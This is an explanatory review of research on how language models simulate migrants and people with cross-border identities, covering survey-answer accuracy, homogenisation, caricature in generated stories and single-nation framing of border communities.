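If a model reads a scale backwards, a study of migrants could reach the opposite of the right conclusion. In our invented care-home example, people in Turkey averaged 3 and people in Germany 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose a model gives second-generation Turkish German women the average view in Turkey but reads the scale backwards. It would answer 8 instead of 3, which would put the women (8 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 1.25 of the way from the Turkish average to the German one. The researcher would think the model had made their views more German than the German average. The model's answers for the two countries would reveal the mistake, because they would average 8 for Turkey and 4 for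 Germany.

### Is relying on the country a mistake?

When Wang added education, occupation and income to a profile that already named the country, the correlation fell by 0.13 on the transformed scale. Adding political views lowered it by 0.12. Wang uses these results to answer the objection that country may simply be the most informative fact in the profile, in which case a sensible forecaster would rely on it too. Wang argues that a forecaster who weighs facts by how informative they are shouldn't get worse when given more of them.

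This is good evidence that the model uses the extra facts badly, but much weaker evidence that it represents each country as a stereotype. A model this small might handle a longer description badly even if its knowledge of the countries was accurate. Wang accepts that the experiments can't separate accurate knowledge from stereotype, and tentatively suggests that the model reproduces what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. The model did well on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80, but ranked countries backwards on several questions about income, health and safety. However, the questions it ranked backwards also have reversed scales, which could explain the same pattern.

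The surveys of real people suggest that a migrant's country of residence deserves a lot of weight, but that their country of birth matters too. A model can't take the country of birth into account if the prompt includes only the fact that the person was born abroad.

### Individuals and their combinations of answers

Wang also checked whether, within each country, the model gave higher answers for the people who had given higher answers in the survey. The median correlation never exceeded 0.028 for either of the two models, whether the prompt told the model to be the person or to predict the person's answer. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21.

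The comparison slightly favours the regression, because Wang fitted it to the real answers, while the model had to produce a single answer per person without seeing any. When Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95 per cent of the variation in the model's answers within countries was random. Averaging many runs for each person would remove that noise, and a rough calculation (0.028 / √0.05) suggests that the correlation would then be about 0.125, still well below 0.21. If two simulated residents of Germany disagree, the main reason is chance, and one of them being born abroad can explain only a small part of the difference.

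People with a mixed cultural identity are also hard to represent because they may differ from others in how their answers combine. The daughter might be devout, believe that women have as much right to a job as men, and see nothing wrong with care homes. A model could exactly match the share of women who hold each view and still never produce a woman who holds all three.

Kumagae and Kaneko designed a measure, the respondent coverage gap, that detects this. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation covers worst, and divide it by the same percentile of the distances between real people. A result of 1 means that the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another sample of real people would.

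On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude method did better, at 1.16. It made up each simulated person by drawing every answer separately from the real answers to that question, ignoring which answers go together. It had the advantage of using real answers from the group it was trying to match, which the models never saw. With 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, three open-weight models still did worse, scoring 1.09 to 1.13, while the crude method had reached 1.00. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, mostly did somewhat better, but none did as well as a statistical model fitted to how pairs of answers go together.

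These results cover American residents in general, and immigrant status was only one of 17 facts that a profile could include. Each group had to contain at least 100 real people, and the American sample had so few immigrants that they could appear only in very broad groups that ignore their country of origin. The averages over all groups also don't show whether the models cover immigrants less well than other Americans.

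### When everyone moves towards the middle

Zhong and colleagues argue that a profile makes models replace the individual with a stereotype of the group. They gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and had them answer 55 of the survey's questions for each person. The profiles covered age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. For accuracy, they calculated the correlation between a person's 55 real answers and the model's 55 answers for that person. To measure the loss of individuality, they used what they call the homogenisation rate:

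1. Sort the real respondents into groups by one attribute, for example immigrants and non-immigrants, and find the centre of each group, which is the median answer to every question.
2. For each person, measure the distance from the group's centre to their real answers, and the distance from the centre to the model's answers for them.
3. Count the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre, and average this share over the six attributes.

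Replacing each respondent with another real person from the same group would give a rate of about 50 per cent. The table shows the results, along with those for a version of the test that used a conversation instead of the profile.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
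| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% |

The accuracy figures are correlations across questions for one person, so they can't be compared directly with Wang's much lower 0.028. A model can score well by predicting high numbers for the questions that most people answer with high numbers. The questions also have scales of different lengths, and almost anyone's answers will tend to be higher on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. Wang warns about this effect, which raised the correlation in the European data from a median of 0.44 for single questions to 0.82 when all the questions were pooled.

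A high homogenisation rate isn't necessarily a sign of stereotyping. Suppose a forecaster knows only which group a person belongs to and has to guess their answer. The expected squared error of the guess is

variance within the group + (guess − group average)²

and it is smallest when the guess equals the group's average. In the care-home example, second-generation Turkish German women averaged 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4 and so a variance of 5.76.

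| Guess for every woman | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The group's own average (5.5) | 5.76 |
| The German average (7) | 8.01 |
| The answer of another woman chosen at random from the group | 11.52 |
| The Turkish average (3) | 12.01 |

The best forecaster would guess 5.5 for everyone and have a homogenisation rate of nearly 100 per cent. Using the answer of another woman chosen at random would give the ideal rate of 50 per cent but twice the error. We'd therefore expect any model that makes a sensible guess from six facts to move towards the centre. Stereotyping would mean moving towards the wrong centre, as in the second and fourth rows.

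The rate doesn't reliably show whether a model has the group's centre right. Over many questions like this one, a model that gave every woman the German average would score close to 100 per cent, the same as a perfect forecast, even though it had reduced the whole group to the country of residence. This is because its answer would be 1.5 points from the centre on each question, while a typical real woman is further away than that.

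A model simulating a hundred women should still vary its answers, but the prompt in this study told the model to give "precise, personalized responses" to one user, which is closer to forecasting. Zhong and colleagues reject accuracy as the explanation for the models' behaviour, because Qwen 2.5 7B became less accurate when given a profile and still moved most people's answers towards the centre. That is a fair point about one small model, but it may also have been forecasting badly.

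Another of their measures provides better evidence of stereotyping. It divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the real distance between them. A perfect forecaster would score about 1, because each simulated group would have the right average. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences, with scores from 1.03 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.77 for QwQ 32B. GPT-5.1, which had the second-highest homogenisation rate, scored 0.95, so it kept the groups about as far apart as they really are, as a good forecaster would. However, the measure doesn't show whether the differences ran in the right direction.

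All of these figures are averages over six attributes, so they don't show how the models treated immigrants in particular. The closest result on migration comes from a test in which the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For five models, the real groups gave a higher homogenisation rate than the shuffled ones on every attribute, including immigration status. But the shuffling didn't hold the other five attributes constant. If immigrants in the sample tended to live on different continents from non-immigrants, the models could have been responding to the continent.

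Even a perfect guess for "immigrant, Europe" would be the average of people from Turkey, Poland, Syria and everywhere else. That average may well be wrong for the father in Cologne, but the fault would lie with the profile, which leaves out his country of origin.

### A conversation in place of a profile

For the last column of the table, the models read a conversation about careers or investments before answering the survey questions as the user. GPT-5 played the user, based on the same respondents' profiles. The homogenisation rate fell for every model, and the average fell from 66 per cent with profiles to 44 per cent with conversations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation preserves more of the individual, because a short label leads the model to a group prototype, while a conversation adds personal detail to the same facts.

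GPT-5 knew facts such as the respondent's age and job but not their views, so it had to guess the other personal details in the conversations. A model couldn't have learned from those guesses what the respondent really thought about God or abortion. For five of the seven models, accuracy was lower with both kinds of conversation than with a profile. GPT-5.1, for example, fell from 0.61 with a profile to 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment ones. Answers can therefore move away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person's views. A rate of 32 per cent also means that the model placed most people further from the centre than they really were.

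The effect of conversation length varied by model. GPT-5.1's rate was 85 per cent after one turn of career advice, 81 per cent after three and 24 per cent after five. It is unclear what in the last two turns caused the drop. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and that of Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed.

The researchers also found that adding true information about a person's values could raise the homogenisation rate. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81 to 93 per cent when they supplemented the profile with short statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly valued family. They warn that an assistant's memory could make stereotyping worse. But a forecaster who learns a little more about someone will still make guesses that are less extreme than the person's real answers, so the increase doesn't show that the guesses got worse. *Improving Cross-Cultural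 Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds whole personas from such statements, and the sensible test is whether these personas bring the model's answers closer to real people's.

Real conversations avoid the problem of invented detail. Zhong and colleagues took 80 of them from PRISM, a collection of people's exchanges with chatbots, and tested four models. Three of the four gave answers significantly further from the group's centre after reading a conversation than after reading a profile. This part of the study includes the only figures for groups defined by immigration status. GPT-5.1's average distance from the centre of the user's group, immigrant or non-immigrant, rose from 1.77 to 1.97, about as much as its distance from the centre of the user's age group. These figures combine immigrants with non-immigrants and measure only distance from the centre, so they can't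 be used to tell whether conversations brought the model's answers closer to immigrants' own.

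## Do models write about people with mixed identities as caricatures?

A lifelike portrait and a caricature can produce the same survey answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play the daughter in Cologne and say what she thinks of a rise in bus fares. In one version, she complains about the cost of getting to work. In another, she complains "as a Turkish daughter" and brings up her grandmother's village and the importance of family, which have little to do with bus fares. Both answers would count as "strongly opposed" on a five-point scale, so the researcher has to read the text to tell them apart.

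Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed measuring caricature in the text a model writes for a persona, using two criteria. Individuation is whether the text differs recognisably from what the model writes without a particular persona. Exaggeration is how far the text amplifies the features associated with the persona. *Shachi* (2025) reran the test on GPT-3.5 with 15 personas, using the same two scores. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it played members of political or marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Perhaps such topics give the model little to write about except the persona.

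Both criteria compare the model's texts with one another rather than with texts by people. A real woman might bring up her grandmother in a conversation about buses, so we'd need to know what women like her say to judge whether the model overdoes it. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) came closer to such a comparison. It had models describe themselves as members of various groups. According to *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), it found that the models amplified the stereotypes present in people's own portrayals.

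Researchers at Penn State made a similar comparison with slightly newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5. They had more than 1,500 simulated people, whose profiles included nationality and race, describe themselves and their skills. The simulated people used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minorities, and emphasized race more, than real people with similar characteristics did.

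There is less evidence about current models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats it as established that models caricature personas, but the three studies it cites for this are all from 2023. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) gave questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness to AI companions whose race was stated in the prompt. Only some of the racial differences in aggression matched historical stereotypes, and the differences varied between the three models tested, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

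### Insiders, outsiders and the model

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with group members' answers and outsiders' guesses, as suggested earlier for Turkish Germans. They recruited 3,200 people to cover 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) also gave 100 answers per identity, after the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America."

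People and models answered questions in their own words about what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, about political issues, and about whether a social media post was offensive. The researchers then tested whether the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' or the members', using six measures of similarity based on shared words, closeness in meaning and position on a five-point scale.

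On the question about life in America, three personas were significantly closer to the outsiders in most of the 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models): a White person (23), a person with impaired vision (18) and a non-binary person (16). On the political questions, the White persona no longer showed this pattern, but the other two did, as did women and Generation Z. GPT-4 brought a persona's identity into an unrelated topic, much like the daughter bringing her grandmother's village into a complaint about buses. When it discussed immigration as someone with impaired vision, it remarked on not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

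The persona closest to a migrant was "an Asian person", which the study doesn't single out. This doesn't show that the models portrayed Asian Americans well. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so it's hard to tell which group's answers a model's answers resemble. They could also be equally far from both. The label also covers both recent arrivals and people whose families came generations ago, and the study didn't separate them.

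A similar study of Turkish Germans would need two groups of outsiders, because Germans without a migration history and people in Turkey may have quite different ideas about people like the daughter. If a model's text resembled one group's guesses more than the other's, that would indicate whose stereotype it had picked up.

The results on flattening were more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than real group members on every question, by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) found that the loss of variety was greater for socially subordinate groups.

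At the same time, the models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the outsiders did. The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern with simulated poll respondents.

Using a name in place of a label helped somewhat. When the prompt called the persona "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man", the answers were often closer to those of real Black men. Whether this would work for migrants is less clear, since you can't tell from a name like Ali which country someone's parents left or where the person grew up.

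Some differences between simulated and real people appear only in a longer exchange. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions held between March and June 2024, in which 19 qualitative researchers each brought the transcript of a real interview and tried to recreate it with a language model. The researchers had been sceptical, and were surprised at first by how similar the model's stories were. After several more questions, they noticed that its answers lacked the context and concrete detail of the originals. They also found it unclear whose perspective the answers represented, and worried that simulated participants would displace the communities they stood for. Their projects covered subjects such as gig work and accessibility, so this isn't evidence about migrants in particular, but it does suggest that a test based on one paragraph per persona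 could make a model look more lifelike than it is.

### Traits that rarely go together

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) studied "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely in survey data, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards incongruous personas than towards congruous ones. They sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion instead of the one the prompt asked for. Models trained on human feedback were easier to steer but expressed less diverse views.

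If the same happened with the daughter, a model told that she is devout and has no objection to care homes might still have her object. The study didn't test migrants, but its definition of incongruity helps explain why they may be difficult for models. Which combinations count as incongruous depends on whose survey answers the researcher uses. In Inglehart and Norris's data, Muslims in the West had moved much less from the average in Islamic countries on religion than on gender equality. So being both devout and egalitarian may be quite ordinary among them, even if it is unusual in their countries of origin. A model that has learned which traits go together in one country could treat a typical member of a diaspora as unusual.

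Attachment to two countries can be another such combination, especially if those countries are in conflict. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, gave four models personas of 193 nationalities in turn and asked which nation came to mind for each of 516 adjectives. The personas named their own country and region more often than other personas did. The four nationalities examined in detail (American, Russian, Indian and Chinese) also associated their own country with mostly positive adjectives. The American persona was most negative about Russia, the Russian about Ukraine and the Indian about Pakistan.

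The question partly shaped these answers because it forced the model to choose a nation for words like "brutal". GPT-4o refused about 7 per cent of the time, almost always when the adjective was negative. The personas' views were also poor substitutes for survey responses. The correlation between their opinions of the United States and those of real people in the same countries was 0.68 for Llama 3.1 but −0.05 for GPT-4o.

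Every persona had a single nationality, so the experiment can't show how a model would portray a woman with a Russian father and a Ukrainian mother. If the prompt described her only as Russian, the model might portray her as hostile to Ukraine when she isn't. A label meant to convey someone's background can also lead a model to assign them opinions about other countries, including the one where they now live.

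### Immigrants in short stories

In most of these experiments, the prompt specified the persona's identity. Stories can also show when a model introduces a foreign background unprompted. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 very short stories set in the United States and written by five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Half the prompts were neutral, such as one about an American student who excels in science. The other half gave one character more power than the other, such as one about an American star student who mentors a struggling one.

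In the unequal stories, the models gave the weaker character a foreign nationality or ancestry 8,919 times and the stronger character 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. In one story, Juan has just moved from Mexico and can't keep up in Spanish class, so Sara, the star student, offers to help him. The model seems to have applied the idea that immigrants struggle with language, even though Spanish was the one language Juan was likely to know.

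The few stronger characters with a foreign background were often stereotypical too. Italy accounted for 42 per cent of these references, and in all but two of those stories the character taught someone to cook Italian food. Claire, for instance, learned to make ravioli from her Italian grandmother. Nguyen and colleagues count immigrants and people of foreign descent together, so their figures don't show whether models treat the second generation differently from the first.

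The ratio of 61.5 overstates the bias, because the prompts had already called the stronger character American. A model that added another nationality, perhaps just to distinguish the two characters, would naturally give it to the weaker one. The researchers partly tested this by having GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 stories about two unequal characters, with the stronger one coming from one of 195 countries. If contrast were the only reason, an Iranian or Canadian mentor should have had foreign pupils about as often as an American one. Foreign characters appeared in 21 of the 1,500 stories whose stronger character was American (1.4 per cent), but in only 151 of the other 291,000 (0.05 per cent). Contrast alone therefore can't explain the result, and the American setting seems to matter.

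Nguyen and colleagues also argue that changing the model made little difference, because the 1.4 per cent is close to the 1.8 per cent in the older stories. But the 1.8 per cent includes neutral stories, which the newer model wasn't asked to write. Among the older unequal stories alone, the rate was about 3.6 per cent, so the newer model may have done this less than half as often, although 21 stories are too few to be sure.

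Models may leave out mixed identities more often than they caricature them. The researchers detected no second nationality in any of the stronger characters in the 292,500 newer stories. Among the roughly 250,000 neutral stories by the older models, only 210 had a character with a foreign nationality or ancestry. The study compares this with the 14.3 per cent of the American population born abroad, but there is little reason to mention where anyone's parents came from in a story of under a hundred words. The method also missed hints such as the name of a city. Still, the figures suggest that once a character has one country, a model will rarely add another unless the user asks.

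A character's name can affect their role even when no nationality is given. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude cast "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The paper links such results to the stereotype of the "perpetual foreigner", which treats people as outsiders however long their families have lived in a country.

In *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024) found a similar pattern in advice. Unlike most researchers, they specified both the country of origin and the country of residence. They told GPT-3.5 that the user was a newcomer to Canada from a particular country, with five years' work experience, and asked what jobs the user could get. The suggested jobs had an average median salary of $46,000 for people from the Philippines,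 Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, and $66,000 for people from New Zealand, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-3.5 suggested "administrative assistant" to everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

The prompt didn't include the user's occupation, so the model had to guess it from the country of origin. Average differences in the jobs immigrants from different countries hold are a poor reason to suggest nursing assistant to one person and nurse to another. The test used only ten countries and an old model, and it wasn't about values, but it shows how a model given both of a person's countries can still base its answer on a stereotype of one.

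In another test, the researchers asked the model in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get. The English answer listed 91 per cent of Canada's recommended childhood vaccines, while the Tamil and Somali answers listed none. The model's weaker command of those languages is a more likely explanation than a stereotype.

A story that mentions someone's background isn't necessarily a caricature, and readers may welcome it. In *MirrorStories* (2024), 26 judges from diverse backgrounds rated stories tailored to a reader's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests above generic ones, including those by human writers. Because the stories combined all these details, the ratings don't show how much ethnicity mattered. Readers might also enjoy a story that contains clichés. But a model that avoided every reference to the daughter's Turkish family wouldn't represent her well either.

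### Communities on both sides of a border

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether models reduce a cross-border identity to one country. It covers nine ethnic groups who live in south-western China and in neighbouring countries such as Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. They include the Dai, the Hmong (whom China classifies as Miao) and the Wa. Sun and colleagues use "identity ossification" to mean the tendency to turn an identity that spans borders into a fixed identity within one state.

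They tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English and Chinese, as follows.

1. For each community, they compiled a reference card from scholarly sources. It covered where its members live, what they call themselves, their migration history, and the customs and religion they share across borders.
2. They wrote 11 open questions per community, such as a request to describe its history or a question about whether someone can be both Dai and Thai. With nine communities, two models and two languages, this produced 396 answers.
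3. For each open question, they separately asked a yes-or-no question about a related cross-border fact, to check whether the model knew it.
4. A version of Claude Sonnet scored each open answer from 4 to 12. High scores went to answers that described cross-border ties, treated identity as fluid and took the community rather than a state as their subject.

Nine people with ties to the communities and training in ethnology also scored 144 of the answers. Their scores agreed fairly well with Claude's (an intraclass correlation of 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

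The researchers then read the low-scoring answers and identified five ways in which they centred a single nation. A model used these five categories to label all 396 answers, and an answer could get more than one label. For comparison, the average score across all answers was about 8.5.

| What the answer does | Answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the community mainly as a Chinese national minority | 66 | 5.48 |
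| Mentions cross-border ties, but only as secondary | 66 | 7.26 |
| Reduces a question of identity to China's official ethnic categories | 19 | 7.21 |
| Denies or plays down a tradition shared across the border | 18 | 8.11 |
| Substitutes the language of state policy on minorities | 14 | 4.93 |

At least one of these patterns appeared in 130 answers, or 32.8 per cent. The rate was 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. GPT-5.1 in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English averaged about 29 per cent. The rate also varied by community, from 14 per cent for the Jingpo, known as Kachin in Myanmar, to 48 per cent for the Dulong, known there as Rawang.

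Both models showed these patterns more often in Chinese than in English. Only DeepSeek used the language of state policy instead of answering. When the researchers asked it in Chinese whether someone could identify as both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, a name that isn't tied to China, it replied that all ethnic groups were equal members of the Chinese national family.

Sun and colleagues call the figure of 32.8 per cent a lower bound, because an answer could centre one nation in a way that the five labels miss. But the figure also includes answers that mention the other countries only in passing, and the human annotators checked the scores, not these labels. The questions may also have encouraged answers about China. "Dai" is the official Chinese name for a group that belongs to a wider family of Tai-speaking peoples, so there is some reason for an answer to "What are the Dai people?" to start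 with China. The researchers acknowledge that all nine communities have an official category in China, and that Chinese offers a ready-made national way of describing them. It's therefore hard to say how much of the difference between the languages comes from language itself.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The results of the yes-or-no questions count against missing knowledge as the explanation. Answers scored 8.50 on average when the model had confirmed the related fact and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection when it described that culture.

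This comparison isn't very precise. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9 points, so knowing the fact could still raise the score by almost a point, which is about the gap between the two models' averages. The test of knowledge is also crude. The right answer usually seems to have been yes, so a model that tends to agree could pass without knowing the fact. On more than a quarter of the questions, DeepSeek failed to give the same clear answer three times in a row.

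Ignorance may explain some of the single-nation answers, but it can't explain all of them. The models gave 130 such answers and failed the yes-or-no question in only 80 of the 396 cases. Even if all 80 failures had led to single-nation answers, at least 50 would have come from a model that had just got the fact right.

The researchers repeated the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had GPT-4.1 score the 591 answers. Again, the fact made no clear difference to the scores (8.45 with it and 8.79 without, p = 0.47). All three models centred a single nation more often in Chinese. Only Qwen, which like DeepSeek comes from a Chinese company, used the language of state policy. The replication also addresses a weakness of the main study, where the researchers scored answers through Claude's web interface and couldn't tell exactly which version they were using.

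*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and storytelling for regional cultures within India. Annotators from 71 regions checked 540 stories by six models and found at least one error in 88 per cent of them. The errors included spelling mistakes and lapses of logic as well as clichés. The researchers then turned the marked passages into factual questions. The models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages, so they could often supply the fact that would have prevented the error. A good score on a quiz about Turkish and German customs would therefore be weak evidence that a model could write a convincing Turkish German character.

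### From border communities to migrants

The nine communities are only an indirect guide to migrants. Many are older than the borders that now divide them, so a person can belong to one even if no one in their family has moved to another country. A good description would present the Wa as one people living in two states, but the daughter in Cologne as one person with ties to two countries. The study also examined how models describe groups, not what values the groups' members hold.

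The two problems can overlap, though. Many Hmong families came to the United States as refugees after 1975, from communities that already spanned several countries. If the father in Cologne were Kurdish, calling him Turkish would reduce his identity to one state, whatever the model wrote about his life in Germany.

Two of the 11 questions come closest to asking about second-generation migrants. One asks about the ethnicity of a person who grew up in Chiang Mai, Thailand, with Dai parents from China, and the other asks whether someone can be both Dai and Thai. These questions and their equivalents for the other communities produced 72 answers in the main study. In 19 of them, about a quarter, the model relied on China's official ethnic categories. For example, GPT-5.1, answering in Chinese, classified a person as Dulong "from the perspective of China's ethnic identification".

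The scoring assumes that a good answer treats identity as fluid, but some children of migrants see theirs as fixed. The study compared the models with its reference cards and didn't ask people from such families how they describe themselves. If the person from Chiang Mai considered herself simply Thai, a model that played her accurately could get the lowest mark for how it framed her identity.

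## Why might models fall back on a single country?

Models gave single-nation answers about border communities even when they had just confirmed that those communities span the border, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The table lists some other possible causes, several of which could apply at once, and what we'd expect to find if each one mattered.

| Possible cause | What we'd expect to find |
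|---|---|
| Writers sort culture by nation | Models reduce even much-discussed diasporas to one nation |
| Little text covers people with a particular pair of countries | Models do better with Turkish Germans than with, say, Turks in Chile |
| Post-training narrows the range of answers | The pretrained model varies its answers more than the assistant built from it |
| Developers pass on their own country's values | Chinese models lean towards China, and American models towards the United States |

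### Text sorted by nation

Methodological nationalism is social scientists' term for the habit of treating nation-states as the natural units of society. Wimmer and Glick Schiller (2002) argue in *Methodological nationalism and beyond* that this habit shaped migration research, which developed alongside Western nation-building. A researcher with this habit might write about the family in Cologne as Turks abroad or as a test of German integration policy, and overlook norms that the family shares with neither country's majority.

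Some of the text that models learn from organizes culture by country. Wikipedia, for instance, groups articles on food under headings such as "Syrian cuisine" and "Irish cuisine". Nobody seems to have measured how much training text does this, though, so the argument relies on examples.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, show why it is risky to infer a model's behaviour from the amount of text alone. They asked models to pick out Arab and Western names, places and dishes from the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6 per cent of Western places but only 80.7 per cent of Arab ones. In English, it found nearly all of both.

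A shortage of text would explain the errors on rare names, but accuracy also fell for Arab names that appeared more than a million times in a large collection of web pages. Many of these are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Words from Persian, Urdu and other languages in Arabic script caused similar confusion, as did the way models store common words as single units. Some of what looks like a preference for the West is therefore a side effect of the language and how models process it. The study tested whether models recognise names, not where they get their values, and it didn't cover migrants.

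### Countries inside the model

If a model has learned to sort culture by nation, its internal activity should differ from country to country. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tested this by removing the country names from statements about 22 countries and training a simple classifier to predict the country from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored 53.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 4.5 for random guessing.

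Some countries shared features, however. The researchers broke the activity down into features that respond to particular subjects. One feature for olives responded to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea responded to 18 of the 22 countries. The researchers also looked only for features that helped to tell countries apart, and every statement had a single country label, so they could easily have missed a feature for families with ties to two countries.

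A model may also hold cultural information that never reaches its answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of myths in 18 open models, found that knowledge missing from a model's answers was more often present in its internal state than absent from it. If this also applies to migrants, a model could represent both of a person's countries internally but write about only one.

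### Why two countries don't simply add up

Text about a particular pair of countries is bound to be scarcer than text about either country, and even text about a single country can be too scarce. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced what the model OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures back to its training data. The model had memorised more items as typical of cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some of the rare ones.

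A model trained on little text about Turkish Germans might combine what it has learned about Turks and Germans, which can produce an answer more extreme than either country's. Suppose the average answer to a question is 5 out of 10 worldwide, 7 in Turkey and 8 in Germany. If the model adds both countries' differences from the world average to that average, it gets 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

Averaging two countries' scores is more sensible than using one country's, but it can still misrepresent migrants and their children. Suppose people in Turkey and people in Germany both rate the importance of the right to hold two passports at 5 out of 10, while second-generation Turkish Germans rate it at 9. Any weighted average of the two countries would still be 5. The question matters more to Turkish Germans because they have ties to both countries, and a model can't learn that from facts about each country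 separately.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared simulated and real answers to Pew surveys of Americans. Among real people, adding the differences associated with each identity predicted the opinions of people who held both identities well. For instance, the opinions of Black Republicans would differ from the national average by roughly the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans. The models' simulated answers did not follow this additive pattern.

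To show this, the researchers compared the errors models make when playing someone with two traits with those they make for each trait alone. A model makes different errors when it plays a Black person than when it plays a Republican. If it takes both traits into account, its errors for a Black Republican should look like the sum of the two. For all eight models, the errors for one trait alone were a better match in 75 to 82 per cent of cases. The figure was 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-4o mini it was 78.4 per cent, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 40.3 per cent if the model had added the traits and 84.3 per cent if it had used only one. Telling GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to take both identities into account didn't help.

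This is the closest we have to direct evidence that models keep one identity and drop the other. It also counts against scarcity as the main cause, because the models failed about equally on common and unusual combinations of traits. But the study covered American groups defined by attributes such as race, religion and party, not migrants. Models might handle two countries differently, because they are competing answers to where someone is from, while race and party describe different things about a person.

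Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found less of a collapse when the cues were indirect. They gave five small models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, and then asked for film recommendations. When a conversation hinted at two of these, the model's internal activity largely combined the two signals, but the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 per cent less than the sum of the changes each hint produced alone. The models may have lost part of one identity when turning that internal activity into an answer, but a list of five films also has limited room to change.

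### Steering towards two countries

Researchers can also try to combine cultures by intervening inside the model. In activation steering, they add a vector v to the model's internal activity h while it writes:

new activity = h + αv

α sets the strength. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) derives such vectors by comparing prompts that say, for example, "I live in Turkey" with prompts that mention no country. For the daughter in Cologne, a researcher could add one vector for Turkey and another for Germany. No published study seems to have tried this with a language model.

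The closest attempt used an image generator. In *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on pictures from each country, recorded how its weights changed, and averaged these changes. As they averaged more countries, the pictures became less faithful to each one. The researchers attribute this to interference between the cultures. However, they scored each picture against one country at a time, so an accurate picture of a Turkish German home might score badly for both Turkey and Germany.

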